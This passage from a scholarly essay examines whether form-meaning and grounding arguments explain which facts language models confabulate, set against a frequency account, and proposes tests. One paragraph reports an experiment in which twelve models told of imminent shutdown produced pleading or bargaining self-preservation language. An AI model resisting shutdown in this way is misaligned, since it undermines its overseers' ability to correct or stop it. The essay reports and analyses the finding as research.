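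Part of the argument also depends on how often models are wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that people give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many subjects, which suggests that they have true beliefs. Mácha replies with a principle from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that interpreting speakers requires assuming that most of what they say is true. Mácha thinks that models state too many falsehoods for this assumption to hold. This claim depends on the error rate, but Mácha does not give one, and models make far fewer errors about capital cities than about the birthdays of obscure people.

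The version of the account published in March 2026 comes closest to predicting which facts models will get wrong, by matching causes to types of error. For example, it attributes copied falsehoods to flawed training text, bad inferences to weak reasoning, and fluent inventions that cleaner data could not remove to the missing propositions. This sorts errors by origin after they occur, but it doesn't predict which capitals or birthdays a model will get wrong. The editing experiments suggest a more specific prediction, that correcting one fact should cause new errors about related facts, but it applies only to edited models.

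### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues define hallucination formally. In simplified notation, for each question *q*, let *R*(*q*) be the set of propositions an ideal reader could draw from reliable texts, and let *A*(*q*) be the set a person would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if *A*(*q*) ⊆ *R*(*q*), meaning that the texts support everything in it. Otherwise the model has hallucinated. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, *R*(*q*) contains light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination. An abstention is always sound because it gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set.

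This definition differs from that of confabulation. If a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna writes correct Python code, Floridi and colleagues count the code as a hallucination, because Klarna's support documents don't cover programming. When a hallucination happens to be true, they call this accidental truth. They apply this idea only to answers that lack support, whereas Alvarado applies it to every true output. Under their definition, a falsehood that the human sources share also counts as sound.

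In the philosophical part of the paper, Floridi and colleagues argue that models give wrong answers because they have no access of their own to the world. People connect words to the world by perceiving, acting and answering to one another for what they say. A model learns patterns in the texts people write, and so benefits from grounding that people have already done. The paper says that models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem in this way without solving it. A model still cannot tell a plausible pattern from a true claim, so Floridi and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable.

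The formal definition gives this conclusion little support. Floridi and colleagues include human experience in their diagram but state that it plays no part in their analysis of hallucination. *R*(*q*) comes from consulting texts, so someone who has only read about photosynthesis can meet the standard as well as someone who has grown plants. And since every abstention is sound, a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, even though it had no grounding. Lack of grounding makes hallucination inevitable only if there is also some pressure to answer.

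The paper says that models succeed on subjects for which the training text contains consistent, accurate and well-distributed examples. This is plausible, and it distinguishes some facts from others. However, consistency, accuracy and distribution are properties of the text. Floridi and colleagues insist that models have no grounding, rather than weak grounding, so the lack of grounding is the same for every fact.

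### A taxonomy of failures

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) do name kinds of question that models should have trouble with. They accept that models capture relations among words, but draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain what is missing. For Heidegger, people understand things as part of a world in which they have purposes, moods and a sense of past and future. A transformer relates tokens only to other tokens, so its space of meanings is "flat". Nothing in that space rules out Aristotle learning from Galileo, who was born almost 1,900 years after Aristotle died. Ackermann and Emanuilov list six features of human understanding that models lack, match each to a type of failure, and illustrate the failures with outputs from GPT-4.

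| What the model lacks | Expected failure | GPT-4's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of time | Muddled order of events | A man puts on his coat, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera |
| Mood | Breaks in tone | A woman alone in a dark room wonders about the gas bill and decides to watch a comedy special |
| Practical sense of objects | Absurd uses | A man without an umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain |
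| Stable relations among things | Confused locations or links | A flashlight that was in the drawer is on the shelf, next to the batteries |
| A place in history | Attitudes that do not fit the setting | A boy in Cold War East Berlin learns that capitalism is the best path |
| Disclosure (Heidegger's term for things showing themselves as they are) | Invented facts | Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950 |

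Only the last output, a false claim about Curie, who died in 1934, is a confabulation. The flashlight answer contradicts the prompt, and the other four are odd turns in invented stories, where there is no fact to get wrong. The row for the Curie claim covers any invented fact on any subject, so it does not predict which facts models should get wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov also show only one output per prompt and no comparison questions, so it is impossible to tell whether the failures are concentrated where they expect.

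The row about time is more promising. It implies that models should make more mistakes about historical order than about other equally well-documented facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov call their predictions falsifiable and recommend testing them on base models. But they also say that a model that puts Aristotle in Galileo's classroom will often give the right dates for both men when asked directly, that later training hides such failures, and that correct answers come from traces of human understanding in the text. Together, these explanations could reconcile almost any result with the theory. A proper test would have to fix in advance the wording of the questions and how large a difference in error rates the theory requires.

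Structuralists attribute models' false statements to a pressure to continue. They argue that a transformer has to produce another token and cannot abstain. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and models sometimes produce it. Kalai and colleagues argue that whether models produce it often enough depends heavily on training.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's one quantitative experiment measured language of self-preservation, such as pleading or bargaining, rather than factual accuracy. They told each of twelve models that it would soon be shut down, with ten trials for each of three versions of the prompt. Ten of the models used more of this language when the prompt included a fictional history of earlier reasoning. A disclaimer that the model had no self or goals reduced it in most of them. The results show that the prompt affects what a model writes, as one would expect from any account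 of text prediction.

### Structuralism without the complaint

Weatherby, in *Language Machines* (2025), accepts the structuralist description of models but does not think it identifies a defect. He sees their fluency as evidence for the structuralist view that language is a web of signs before anyone uses it to refer to things. In an interview with Robin Manley, he says that the whole system of signs determines meaning, and that reference is one of the functions that emerge from it. He criticizes what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of looking for something that people do better or more truly than machines. Vromen likewise argues that a theory of meaning for language models should do without reference, and does not treat its absence as a fault.

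Weatherby is not trying to explain errors in general, but he gives the most specific explanation of a single error, which Farrell (2025) quotes in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*. Weatherby asked a model about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, by the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, and about a book on Adorno and mathematics by his colleague Matthew Handelman. The model was fairly accurate about the first, but its answers about the second kept including the claim that mathematics is socially constructed, which is not Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that this happened because people have written a great deal about *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and very little about Handelman's topic, so the model reproduced claims from nearby debates instead. Scholars in the area often say that mathematics is socially constructed, and far-right writers attack the Frankfurt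 School, the group around Adorno, for such ideas. In the interview with Manley, Weatherby similarly suspects that some hallucinations come from internet memes, which are prominent online but unrepresentative of how people speak.

This explanation accounts for why a model gets one book right and the other wrong, and for the content of the mistake. But it is a guess about a single case, made after seeing the answers, and Weatherby did not count the texts. Someone could test it by choosing other pairs of books, counting the texts about each and identifying the most common claims in the surrounding literature before questioning a model. The explanation agrees with the frequency account, on which models confabulate about facts that are rare in their training text. It also implies that the false statement will often be a common claim about a better-known neighbouring subject. This further idea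 draws partly on structuralism, because it depends on which words and topics lie close together, but it does not require that models lack reference.

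## What has been proved about recovering meaning from text?

Others have since tried to prove what Bender and Koller argued from thought experiments. Their theorems are more precise than the octopus story, but they are narrower than the papers' titles suggest and have little direct bearing on factual mistakes.

### Which expressions have the same value?

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests that Bender and Koller discussed. These tests record that two expressions, such as 3 plus 5 and 8, have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call such a record an assertion and imagine a learner with an "assertion oracle". The learner picks two expressions and some surrounding text, and the oracle replies whether the expressions have the same value there. This gives the learner more help than any real collection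 of text, because it chooses its own questions and every reply is correct.

The learner needs two programs. The first, μ, produces a representation of each expression and may consult the oracle only a finite number of times before doing so. The second, δ, compares two representations without the oracle and decides whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. If ⟦*e* | κ⟧ is the value, or denotation, of expression *e* in context κ, then δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e′*) | κ) must return "yes" exactly when ⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e′* | κ⟧.

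A learner can work out which expressions have the same value if each expression keeps its value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries an oracle on whether each one equals the target expression, and records the position of the first match. In simple arithmetic, the first match for both "2+2" and "3+1" is "4", so they get the same representation. This representation captures that the two are equal, but not what four objects look like.

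Recovering meaning from text can become impossible when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe short programs in which a function, leq(), checks whether a number *n* is less than another number, M. Each program shows its own *n*, but they all share one value of M, which never appears in the text. The learner must work out when leq() has the same value as True. If M is infinite, they always match. A learner that tries values of *n* up to 1,000 will find a match every time, but it would also do so if M were 1,001, in which case leq() would be False when *n* is 1,001. Wherever the learner stops, some finite M fits all the results so far, so no learner can handle every possible M. An English version of the example begins "There is a number" and then compares other numbers with it.

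In the proof, a learner succeeds only if it makes no errors over an unlimited range. A learner that decided M was infinite after a thousand matches would fail even if it was right about every program anyone ever writes. If *n* could not exceed a million, the learner could find any M in that range with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The context κ also includes only surrounding text, not the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

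The result is also weak evidence that the learner fails for lack of grounding. Running the programs would help in the Java example but not here, because each run reveals whether leq() is True for one value of *n*, which the oracle already supplies. A person with a computer would also fail unless she could look up M, because no finite number of observations can establish a claim about infinitely many cases.

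In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested a less extreme case with real models. They trained a small model, built like GPT-2, on pairs of equivalent logical formulas. A simple classifier then used the model's internal representations to judge whether two new formulas had the same truth value. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 98.8% of the time in a strongly transparent language, but only 79.9% in a version where one part of a formula could reverse the value of another. The text included the part that caused the reversal, so the result shows that context-dependence makes learning harder, but not impossible.

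### How often can a listener tell what a speaker meant?

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, study intended meaning, and they allow for partial success. They describe language use with three random variables:

- *M* is the meaning a speaker intends.
- *C* is the context, which is everything except the current utterance, including the people present and the earlier conversation.
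- *U* is the utterance.

A human listener who shares the context uses *U* and *C* to guess *M*. The theorems concern a listener who has only *U*.

Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to 1 bit, four to 2 bits and ten to about 3.32 bits. *H*(*M*|*U*) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance, and it has two parts:

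*H*(*M*|*U*) = *H*(*M*|*U*,*C*) + *I*(*M*;*C*|*U*)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context. The second is the information that context adds to the utterance. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the first part is usually small because people mostly understand one another. If so, context resolves most of the uncertainty that the words leave.

For example, suppose a language has only five words, "bat", "crane", "mole", "seal" and "bank". Each word has two senses, and the speaker is equally likely to mean any of the ten. Before she speaks, the uncertainty about her meaning is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Her word removes 2.32 bits and leaves two equally likely senses, so *H*(*M*|*U*) = 1 bit. If the surroundings always reveal which sense she means, then *H*(*M*|*U*,*C*) = 0 and *I*(*M*;*C*|*U*) = 1 bit.

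A language model turns the utterance into an internal representation, *Z*, from which a decoder can try to recover the meaning. This cannot add information about the speaker, so *H*(*M*|*Z*) is at least *H*(*M*|*U*). Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error, then limits the probability *p* of recovering the exact meaning:

*p* ≤ 1 − [*H*(*M*|*U*) − *H*₂(*p*)] / log₂(|*M*| − 1)

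Here |*M*| is the number of possible meanings, and *H*₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Since *p* appears on both sides, we have to solve for the ceiling numerically.

With ten meanings and 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, the bound limits a guesser's accuracy to about 0.865. But the best guesser in the five-word language scores only 0.5, because every word leaves two equally likely senses. The bound is loose here because it depends on how much uncertainty remains, not on how it is distributed. About one bit would also remain if each word had one sense with probability 0.865 and nine others with probability 0.015 each, and the best guesser in that language would score 0.865.

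### Subtitles and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell compared the ceilings with the performance of six models, three trained only on text and three on both text and images. In Mandarin, a speaker can ask "have chewing gum?" and leave out "you" if the context makes it obvious. The models had to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker had in mind. The pronoun was missing from 20.3% of the 904,996 utterances, which came from Chinese television subtitles. The calculated ceiling was about 0.93. A simple baseline that copied the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 0.85, and none of the models did much better.

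These scores are high mainly because the answer is visible in nearly 80% of the sentences. Among sentences with a dropped pronoun, the baseline is right only about a quarter of the time, and a model would need to get about two-thirds of them right to score 0.93. The ceiling also seems to apply to a different task from the models' task. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 forms of *U* (the 12 pronouns and a gap), while the models received whole sentences. The other words in a sentence may provide clues, so a model could exceed 0.93 without contradicting the theorem.

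The models trained on images received only the subtitles, not the scenes, so they lacked information about who was speaking to whom. No earlier training could supply it. A native Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle on its own would face the same limit. Despite the paper's title, the theorem limits what anyone can infer from an utterance without its context, whether they learned the language from text or experience. A chatbot that has the earlier conversation already has part of the context *C*.

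The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips, with messages such as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the human listener chose the right chip. The models then estimated the colour from the message alone, as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, the ceiling was 0.70, and every model scored below it.

That ceiling comes from a second theorem, for continuous meanings, whose proof has a gap, so the figure of 0.70 for colours is not a proven limit. The proof places reference points at least twice the tolerance apart and assumes that a guess within the tolerance of the true meaning has the same nearest reference point. This can fail where two reference points are about equally close. For example, on a line from 0 to 0.8 with reference points at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.2, the meaning might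 be equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.21 whatever the speaker says. A guess of 0.2 would then always succeed, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.77.

### Intended meaning and truth

Recovering what someone meant does not show whether it is true, as with the flat-earth pamphlet. If a speaker states a myth clearly, *H*(*M*|*U*) is close to zero and the theorem allows near-perfect recovery of a false claim. A clear question can also get a false answer, as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays show. A lower bound on factual error requires a different quantity, such as Kalai and colleagues' count of facts that appear only once in the training text.

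The same limit applies to a theorem that supports learning meaning from text. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) study entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. One sentence then entails a second exactly when a speaker who has said the first is as likely to add the second as to repeat the first. For example, everyone who believes "Ann has two cats" also believes "Ann has a cat", so a speaker who has said the first is as likely to add the second as to repeat the first. But a speaker who has said "Ann has a cat" is less likely to add "Ann has two cats" than to repeat the sentence, because some of these speakers think she has only one.

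A similar result has been proved for speakers who balance informativeness against brevity. A perfect model of such speakers' text would contain all the entailments, but recovering them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. More importantly for confabulation, the proof assumes that speakers are sincere, but not that they are correct. If everyone believes a myth, the model can learn what follows from it without any sign that it is false.

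### Ambiguous questions, confident answers

A question's intended meaning affects accuracy when a model answers without knowing what the question is about. If a question has two equally likely readings with different answers, a model that always gives only one of the answers will be wrong half the time, even if it knows every relevant fact. This suggests that errors should concentrate where meaning depends on a situation the text does not describe. The prediction is reconstructed from the theorems, whose authors do not make it about confabulation.

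Others come closer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) uses the entropy of a user's intent, given the conversation so far, to explain why a model "confidently answers the wrong question". According to the paper, a larger model only gets better at guessing what the average user wants. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) derives a related limit for prompts. If a user might want any of 1,024 equally likely tasks, a prompt with less than 9 bits of information about the intended task must sometimes lead to the wrong one. A longer prompt helps only if it adds information about the task.

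In the most direct experiment, reported in *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that omitted the main thing it referred to. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
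| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong answers among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The context prediction holds for the answers that models attempted. In 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong when the referent was missing, and 20 went from wrong to right. But the models did not make more false statements overall, because they asked for clarification or declined to answer a third of the time. Two human raters had marked many of these replies as errors, and Sadi and colleagues corrected 247 labels before the analysis. Without that correction, the models would have seemed to confabulate much more.

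The models usually did not indicate when they were guessing. A hedge such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to the complete ones. Of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions, 27 mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged such remarks.

The subject of a question affected the error rate more than a missing referent did. After Sadi and colleagues excluded 14 defective questions, removing the referent raised the error rate from 34.1% to 48.8%, while the rate was 28.6% for general questions and 54.5% for specialist ones. Rarity in the training text might explain the second difference, but many of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit false answers from models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of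 rarity.

Larger surveys find a similar pattern with weaker designs. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o. Of the features they measured, lack of specificity had the strongest link to hallucination and was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of a riskier rating. For rare words, the factor was only 1.1. This weak link is not much evidence against the frequency account, since a question about an obscure person's birthday can consist entirely of common words apart from the name. The study is also correlational, and it scores answers against a reference, so a true answer to another reading of the question can count as a hallucination.

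Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, give an example of this problem. GPT-4o answered the question in their title with "Leicester City", but the dataset's answer was "Manchester City". The Championship is the second division of English football, where Leicester has played in recent years and Manchester City has not, so GPT-4o's answer may be the better one. A classifier that was right only about three-quarters of the time labelled between 16% and 53% of questions in four popular tests as underspecified. Another model then rewrote these questions to make them clear. Scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons and fell by 1.6 in the other, but the rewriting model had access to the expected answers and may have put hints into the questions.

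In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that could search the web and ask yes-or-no questions. Each of the 210 problems described features shared by an obscure target and a more popular alternative, and only the simulated user had the details that separated them. The best model, GPT-5, got 13.73% right. Without search or questions it scored 7.62%, and search alone raised this only to 9.52%, because search could not reveal which thing the user had in mind. When Deng and colleagues supplied the missing details, it scored 67.88%. The scores were low partly because the team revised any problem that at least two of three test models could solve without asking. The targets were also obscure, so the frequency account would predict errors too, and the extra details may have made those targets easier to find as well as clarifying the request.

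GPT-5 could have asked for the details but seldom did. On a sample of the problems, requiring it to ask at least eight questions raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%. The errors come from answering too soon, which Kalai and colleagues would attribute to tests that reward guessing. They do not show that the model lacks a link between words and the world, because a person who had to name the target without asking would also have been guessing.

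## What testable predictions follow from the arguments?

A prediction from a form-meaning argument can help explain confabulation only if it specifies a class of facts in advance and could turn out to be wrong. It must also differ from the prediction of the frequency account, which is that confabulation depends on model size and on how rarely a fact appears in the training text. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) similarly argue in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* that each test of understanding should specify a skill, a task and a domain, because observers can interpret a score for "understanding" in general however they like.

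By itself, the claim that models err because they lack meaning does not predict which facts they will get wrong, since a lack of meaning would affect the capital of France and a stranger's birthday alike. Emily Bender came close to making such a prediction in remarks that Fortune (2023) published. She said that models only ever make things up, and that when their text is correct, "that is by chance". In the longer quotation in TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up*, she expected the failures that remain after tuning to be harder for readers to notice, "because they are more obscure". But the frequency account predicts errors on much the same facts, since obscure facts are mostly rare in text. Her reason also has more to do with readers than with meaning. People who rate a model's replies can correct only the mistakes they notice, so obscure mistakes would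 survive tuning even in a model that grasped meaning.

### Six predictions

More specific predictions require extra assumptions. Bender and Koller do not present any of the six predictions below as a claim about confabulation, though their paper supplies several of the premises. The predictions about kinds of question also assume that the model answers rather than abstains.

The perceptual prediction is that errors concentrate on facts that people learn by seeing, touching and acting. Its premise is that the octopus has never observed a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects. The prediction also assumes that text fails to convey what coconuts look like, which is doubtful, because people who have seen coconuts describe them. Some papers nevertheless make similar claims. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025)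 cites Bender and Koller when it attributes models' mistakes about the real world to a lack of grounding. One of its examples is BERT, an early text-only model that rated hummingbirds more likely to be the "largest" birds in the world than the "smallest". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) similarly holds that a system loses whatever it cannot look up in its own perception. The prediction would fail if models confabulated no more about colours and textures than about dates and places that texts state equally often.

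The text-bias prediction is that where texts misreport the world, models repeat the texts. Bender and Koller mention in passing that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things, and give the example of four-legged dogs. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so writers seldom say so, but they do mention a dog with three. This leads to confabulation only if a model reproduces the lopsided counts and does not correct them from other passages, such as a statement that dogs are quadrupeds. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, made this prediction about colour before testing it. They expected models' colour associations to "differ drastically" from human perception because models have to rely on inaccurate reports. If models gave the usual colour even where texts more often mention an unusual one, that would be evidence against the prediction.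 In the simplest frequency account, only statements of the true fact count, so models should answer correctly wherever there are many of them, even if a falsehood is more common. If competing falsehoods were also counted, the frequency account would lead to the same prediction as text bias, without any reference to meaning.

If a model has learned only form, it processes two questions with the same meaning as different strings. The wording prediction is that its answer about the same fact should change when the question is reworded. Work by Niven and Kao, which Bender and Koller cite, offers some support. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but fell to the level of guessing when the researchers added examples that negated one part of the original. However, the prediction assumes that a model can't learn to treat paraphrases alike from form alone, and the distributional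 hypothesis suggests that it can. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in similar contexts, so a learner of pure form should treat them alike.

Ackermann and Emanuilov do make the wording prediction. They call hallucination "volatile" because small changes in a prompt can change the outcome, and they deny that this reflects uncertainty about stored facts. The frequency account also predicts unstable answers, but mainly for rare facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, where the model is guessing. The informative cases are therefore well-documented facts. If a model's answers about those facts stay the same however the prompt is reworded, the wording prediction is wrong.

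The context prediction is that models make more errors where meaning depends on a situation the text does not describe. It combines Cheng and Cotterell's quantity *I*(*M*;*C*|*U*), the information about meaning that context adds to an utterance, with the assumption that a model settles on one reading instead of asking. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that text-only models may interpret speakers successfully where the words carry a lot of information about the meaning. By the same reasoning, confabulation should increase with *I*(*M*;*C*|*U*), even among questions whose possible answers are all common facts. If the error rate stayed flat, that would count against the prediction. But confirming it would show only that models lack information about the situation, as a person reading the same text would.

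The no-truth-signal prediction is that nothing inside a model separates true statements from false ones. One source is Mácha's view that models do not represent propositions. Another is a Scientific American essay. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers the term "bullshit" to "hallucination" on the grounds that ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world". That claim is about what the program aims at, and it applies to true and false outputs alike. It yields the prediction only if a system that does not aim at truth contains no trace of it. This assumption doesn't follow from the claim, because a system can carry reliable information as a by-product, as tree rings record a tree's age.

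Unlike the other predictions about errors, this one concerns a model's internal states and names no class of facts. It suits Pavlick, who, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), wants to settle the dispute about grounding by studying models' representations instead of through thought experiments. Researchers could refute the prediction by training a simple classifier on the model's internal states alone to separate true from false statements about cities, then showing that it also works for statements about animals. The statements would need to include rare truths and popular myths, because otherwise the classifier might be detecting how familiar a statement is, which the frequency account can easily explain.

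Finally, the grounding prediction is that links to the world should reduce confabulation more than additional text does. It draws on Bender and Koller, who concede that a model might learn meaning from data that contains more than form, and who hold that the amount of text is irrelevant. Neither point is about falsehoods, so the prediction also assumes that a model with more meaning makes fewer false statements. Paik and colleagues proposed a limited version, in which training on images partly corrects errors about colour. On the frequency account, images should help only where they supply facts that the text lacks, and sentences stating those facts should help too. If such sentences worked as well as the images, the grounding prediction would fail.

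### Four questions

The table applies the perceptual, text-bias and context predictions, grouped as "grounding arguments", to four questions. In the last, a speaker points at a country on a wall map that the model cannot see.

| Question | Grounding arguments expect | Frequency account expects | Do they disagree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What colour is a banana usually? | An error, because people learn this by looking | A correct answer, if texts state the colour often | Yes, if texts do |
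| What is the capital of France? | A correct answer, because people can learn this from words | A correct answer | No |
| When is an obscure mathematician's birthday? | No special difficulty, because people learn birthdays from words | An error, because few texts give the date | Yes |
| "What is the capital of this one?" | An error, because the text does not identify the country | No special difficulty, because capitals are common facts | Yes, but a person without the map would also have to guess |

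Birthdays are the most awkward case for the grounding arguments. Birthdays and dissertation titles are typical subjects of confabulation, yet people also learn almost all of them from other people's words, not from perception. A defender could reply that a person would at least notice not knowing the date. But the ability to notice gaps in one's knowledge need not come from perception.

The colour of bananas is hard to use as a test of the grounding arguments, though it looks like the best case for them. Current chatbots can correctly give the colour as yellow, but many were trained on more than text. Even an error by a text-only model would be hard to interpret, because texts may not often state that colour.

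### Obvious facts can be rare in text

People usually leave out what their listeners already know. Paik and colleagues trace this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the situation requires. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". Paik and colleagues also asked people to rate the colours of 521 common objects, and counted how often a colour word comes directly before each object's name in the same collection. They found that writers mention an object's colour less often when it is more predictable. On average, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, 9.7% of mentions of objects with a few typical colours, such as apples, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

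The main confound in testing the perceptual prediction is that texts rarely state obvious facts. If a text-only model gets the colour of a carrot wrong, the reason may be that it has never seen a carrot, or that few texts say carrots are orange. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes evidence that this rarity matters. Some models became better at predicting the typical properties of things after further training on only the text of children's books, which are more likely to state the obvious.

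A fair test has to count how often the fact itself is stated, because choosing questions made of common words doesn't remove the confound. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask whether frying fish is usually louder than steaming fish, which uses familiar words for a comparison that hardly anyone writes down. They chose questions whose answers people can imagine but rarely express, so their test combines perceptual content with rarity. When they checked the frequency of the words, they found that most models' wrong answers came on questions with more common words, not rarer ones.

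Counting pairs such as "yellow banana" is only a start, because it misses "bananas are yellow" and "the fruit turns yellow as it ripens". Text can also indicate a colour indirectly, for example by comparing a raincoat to a banana. Counting only direct statements might therefore underestimate how much the text conveys about perceptual facts, and so make models look better at them than they are.

### A design that would separate them

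A suitable experiment would hold the frequency of facts fixed while varying their kind. It would use a text-only base model whose training text is public, so researchers could count how often the text states each fact. *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of the people and things that facts are about, and reports that this estimates fact frequency better than matching strings of characters.

For each beetle in a large collection, for instance, the researchers could ask what colour its wing cases are and what year it was named. Asking both questions about the same beetle would keep the model's general familiarity with the subject constant, though the two facts would still need similar counts. Each question would offer four possible answers and "I don't know", because a random guess among 11 colours is right far more often than one among 365 birthdays. The researchers would count "I don't know" separately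 from false answers.

The following table gives possible cell sizes, with invented confabulation rates to show what support for the perceptual prediction might look like.

| Times the text states the fact | Perceptual facts | Facts learned from words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 600 facts, 60% false answers | 600 facts, 60% false answers |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 600 facts, 20% false answers | 600 facts, 10% false answers |

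The frequency account expects the two columns to match within each row. The perceptual prediction expects more false answers in the perceptual column, at least for common facts. The statistical interaction is the difference between the gaps in the two rows:

*D* = (20 − 10) − (60 − 60) = 10 percentage points

A positive *D* means that additional text helps less with perceptual facts than with others. This follows naturally from Bender and Koller's view that the amount of text is irrelevant. On a strict reading of that view, the error rate for perceptual facts should not fall at all as they appear more often in the text, so the invented numbers show a milder effect than it predicts. If the perceptual column were 10 points higher than the other column in both rows, *D* would be zero. The perceptual prediction would still be supported, but additional text would help equally with both kinds of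 fact.

With 600 facts per cell and independent answers, the standard error of *D* is √[(0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.09)/600] ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points. The experiment would then detect a true difference of 10 points about 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. With only 100 facts per cell, the standard error would be about 8.5 points, and the experiment would usually miss the difference. The model would also have to be weak enough to get some common facts wrong, because two error rates near zero could hardly differ.

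A search for studies that cross the kind of fact with its frequency found none, though several come close:

- *COMPS* (2022) compares models' accuracy on five kinds of property, including visual and encyclopedic ones, but apparently without matching them for frequency.
- Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, compare versions of GPT-3 with people on different kinds of relation, and report weaknesses in ordering things by size and intensity.
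- *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) divides words into common and rare groups, but it tests ratings of how strongly people perceive things through each sense, not factual answers.
- *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that fact frequency strongly predicts recall, but its comparison is between languages, not between perceptual and other facts.

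Researchers could also change the training text instead of matching facts within it. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) compares models trained with different shares of text about the visual world. In an example about colour constancy (an object's colour tends to look the same under different lighting), a model with a 25% share answered correctly and models with larger shares did not. One example is very little evidence, but researchers could use this method to test the grounding prediction by adding a matching set of models trained on pictures.

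### "It was never meant as a forecast"

Defenders of Bender and Koller can fairly object that the argument is about understanding and was never meant to forecast errors. Bender and Koller allow that a system could score highly by memorising responses "where perfection is not expected anyway", so an accurate model doesn't refute them. Errors wouldn't settle the matter either. Sugawara and Tsugita point out that even a person might fail the octopus test, so failing it doesn't prove a lack of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Evidence of how often models get birthdays wrong would probably not have changed many of their minds.

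But Bender and Koller do make some predictions. Besides the failed claim about arithmetic, they write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They don't say how sensitive the test must be, so anyone could dismiss a model's success by saying that the test was too easy. They also treat patterns of error as evidence, as with BERT's collapse on negated arguments, and recommend that researchers analyse both errors and successes to find out what a model has learned.

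The defence protects the argument about understanding, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use that argument alone to explain confabulation. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite Bender and Koller and Merrill and colleagues when they attribute models' mistakes to a lack of grounding. If the argument implies nothing about errors, Bender and Koller's paper cannot support that explanation, and the theorem from Merrill and colleagues is not about factual errors either. The explanation then depends on an extra assumption, such as that text cannot convey how things look, which needs its own evidence.

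## Does rarity in the training text explain which facts models get wrong?

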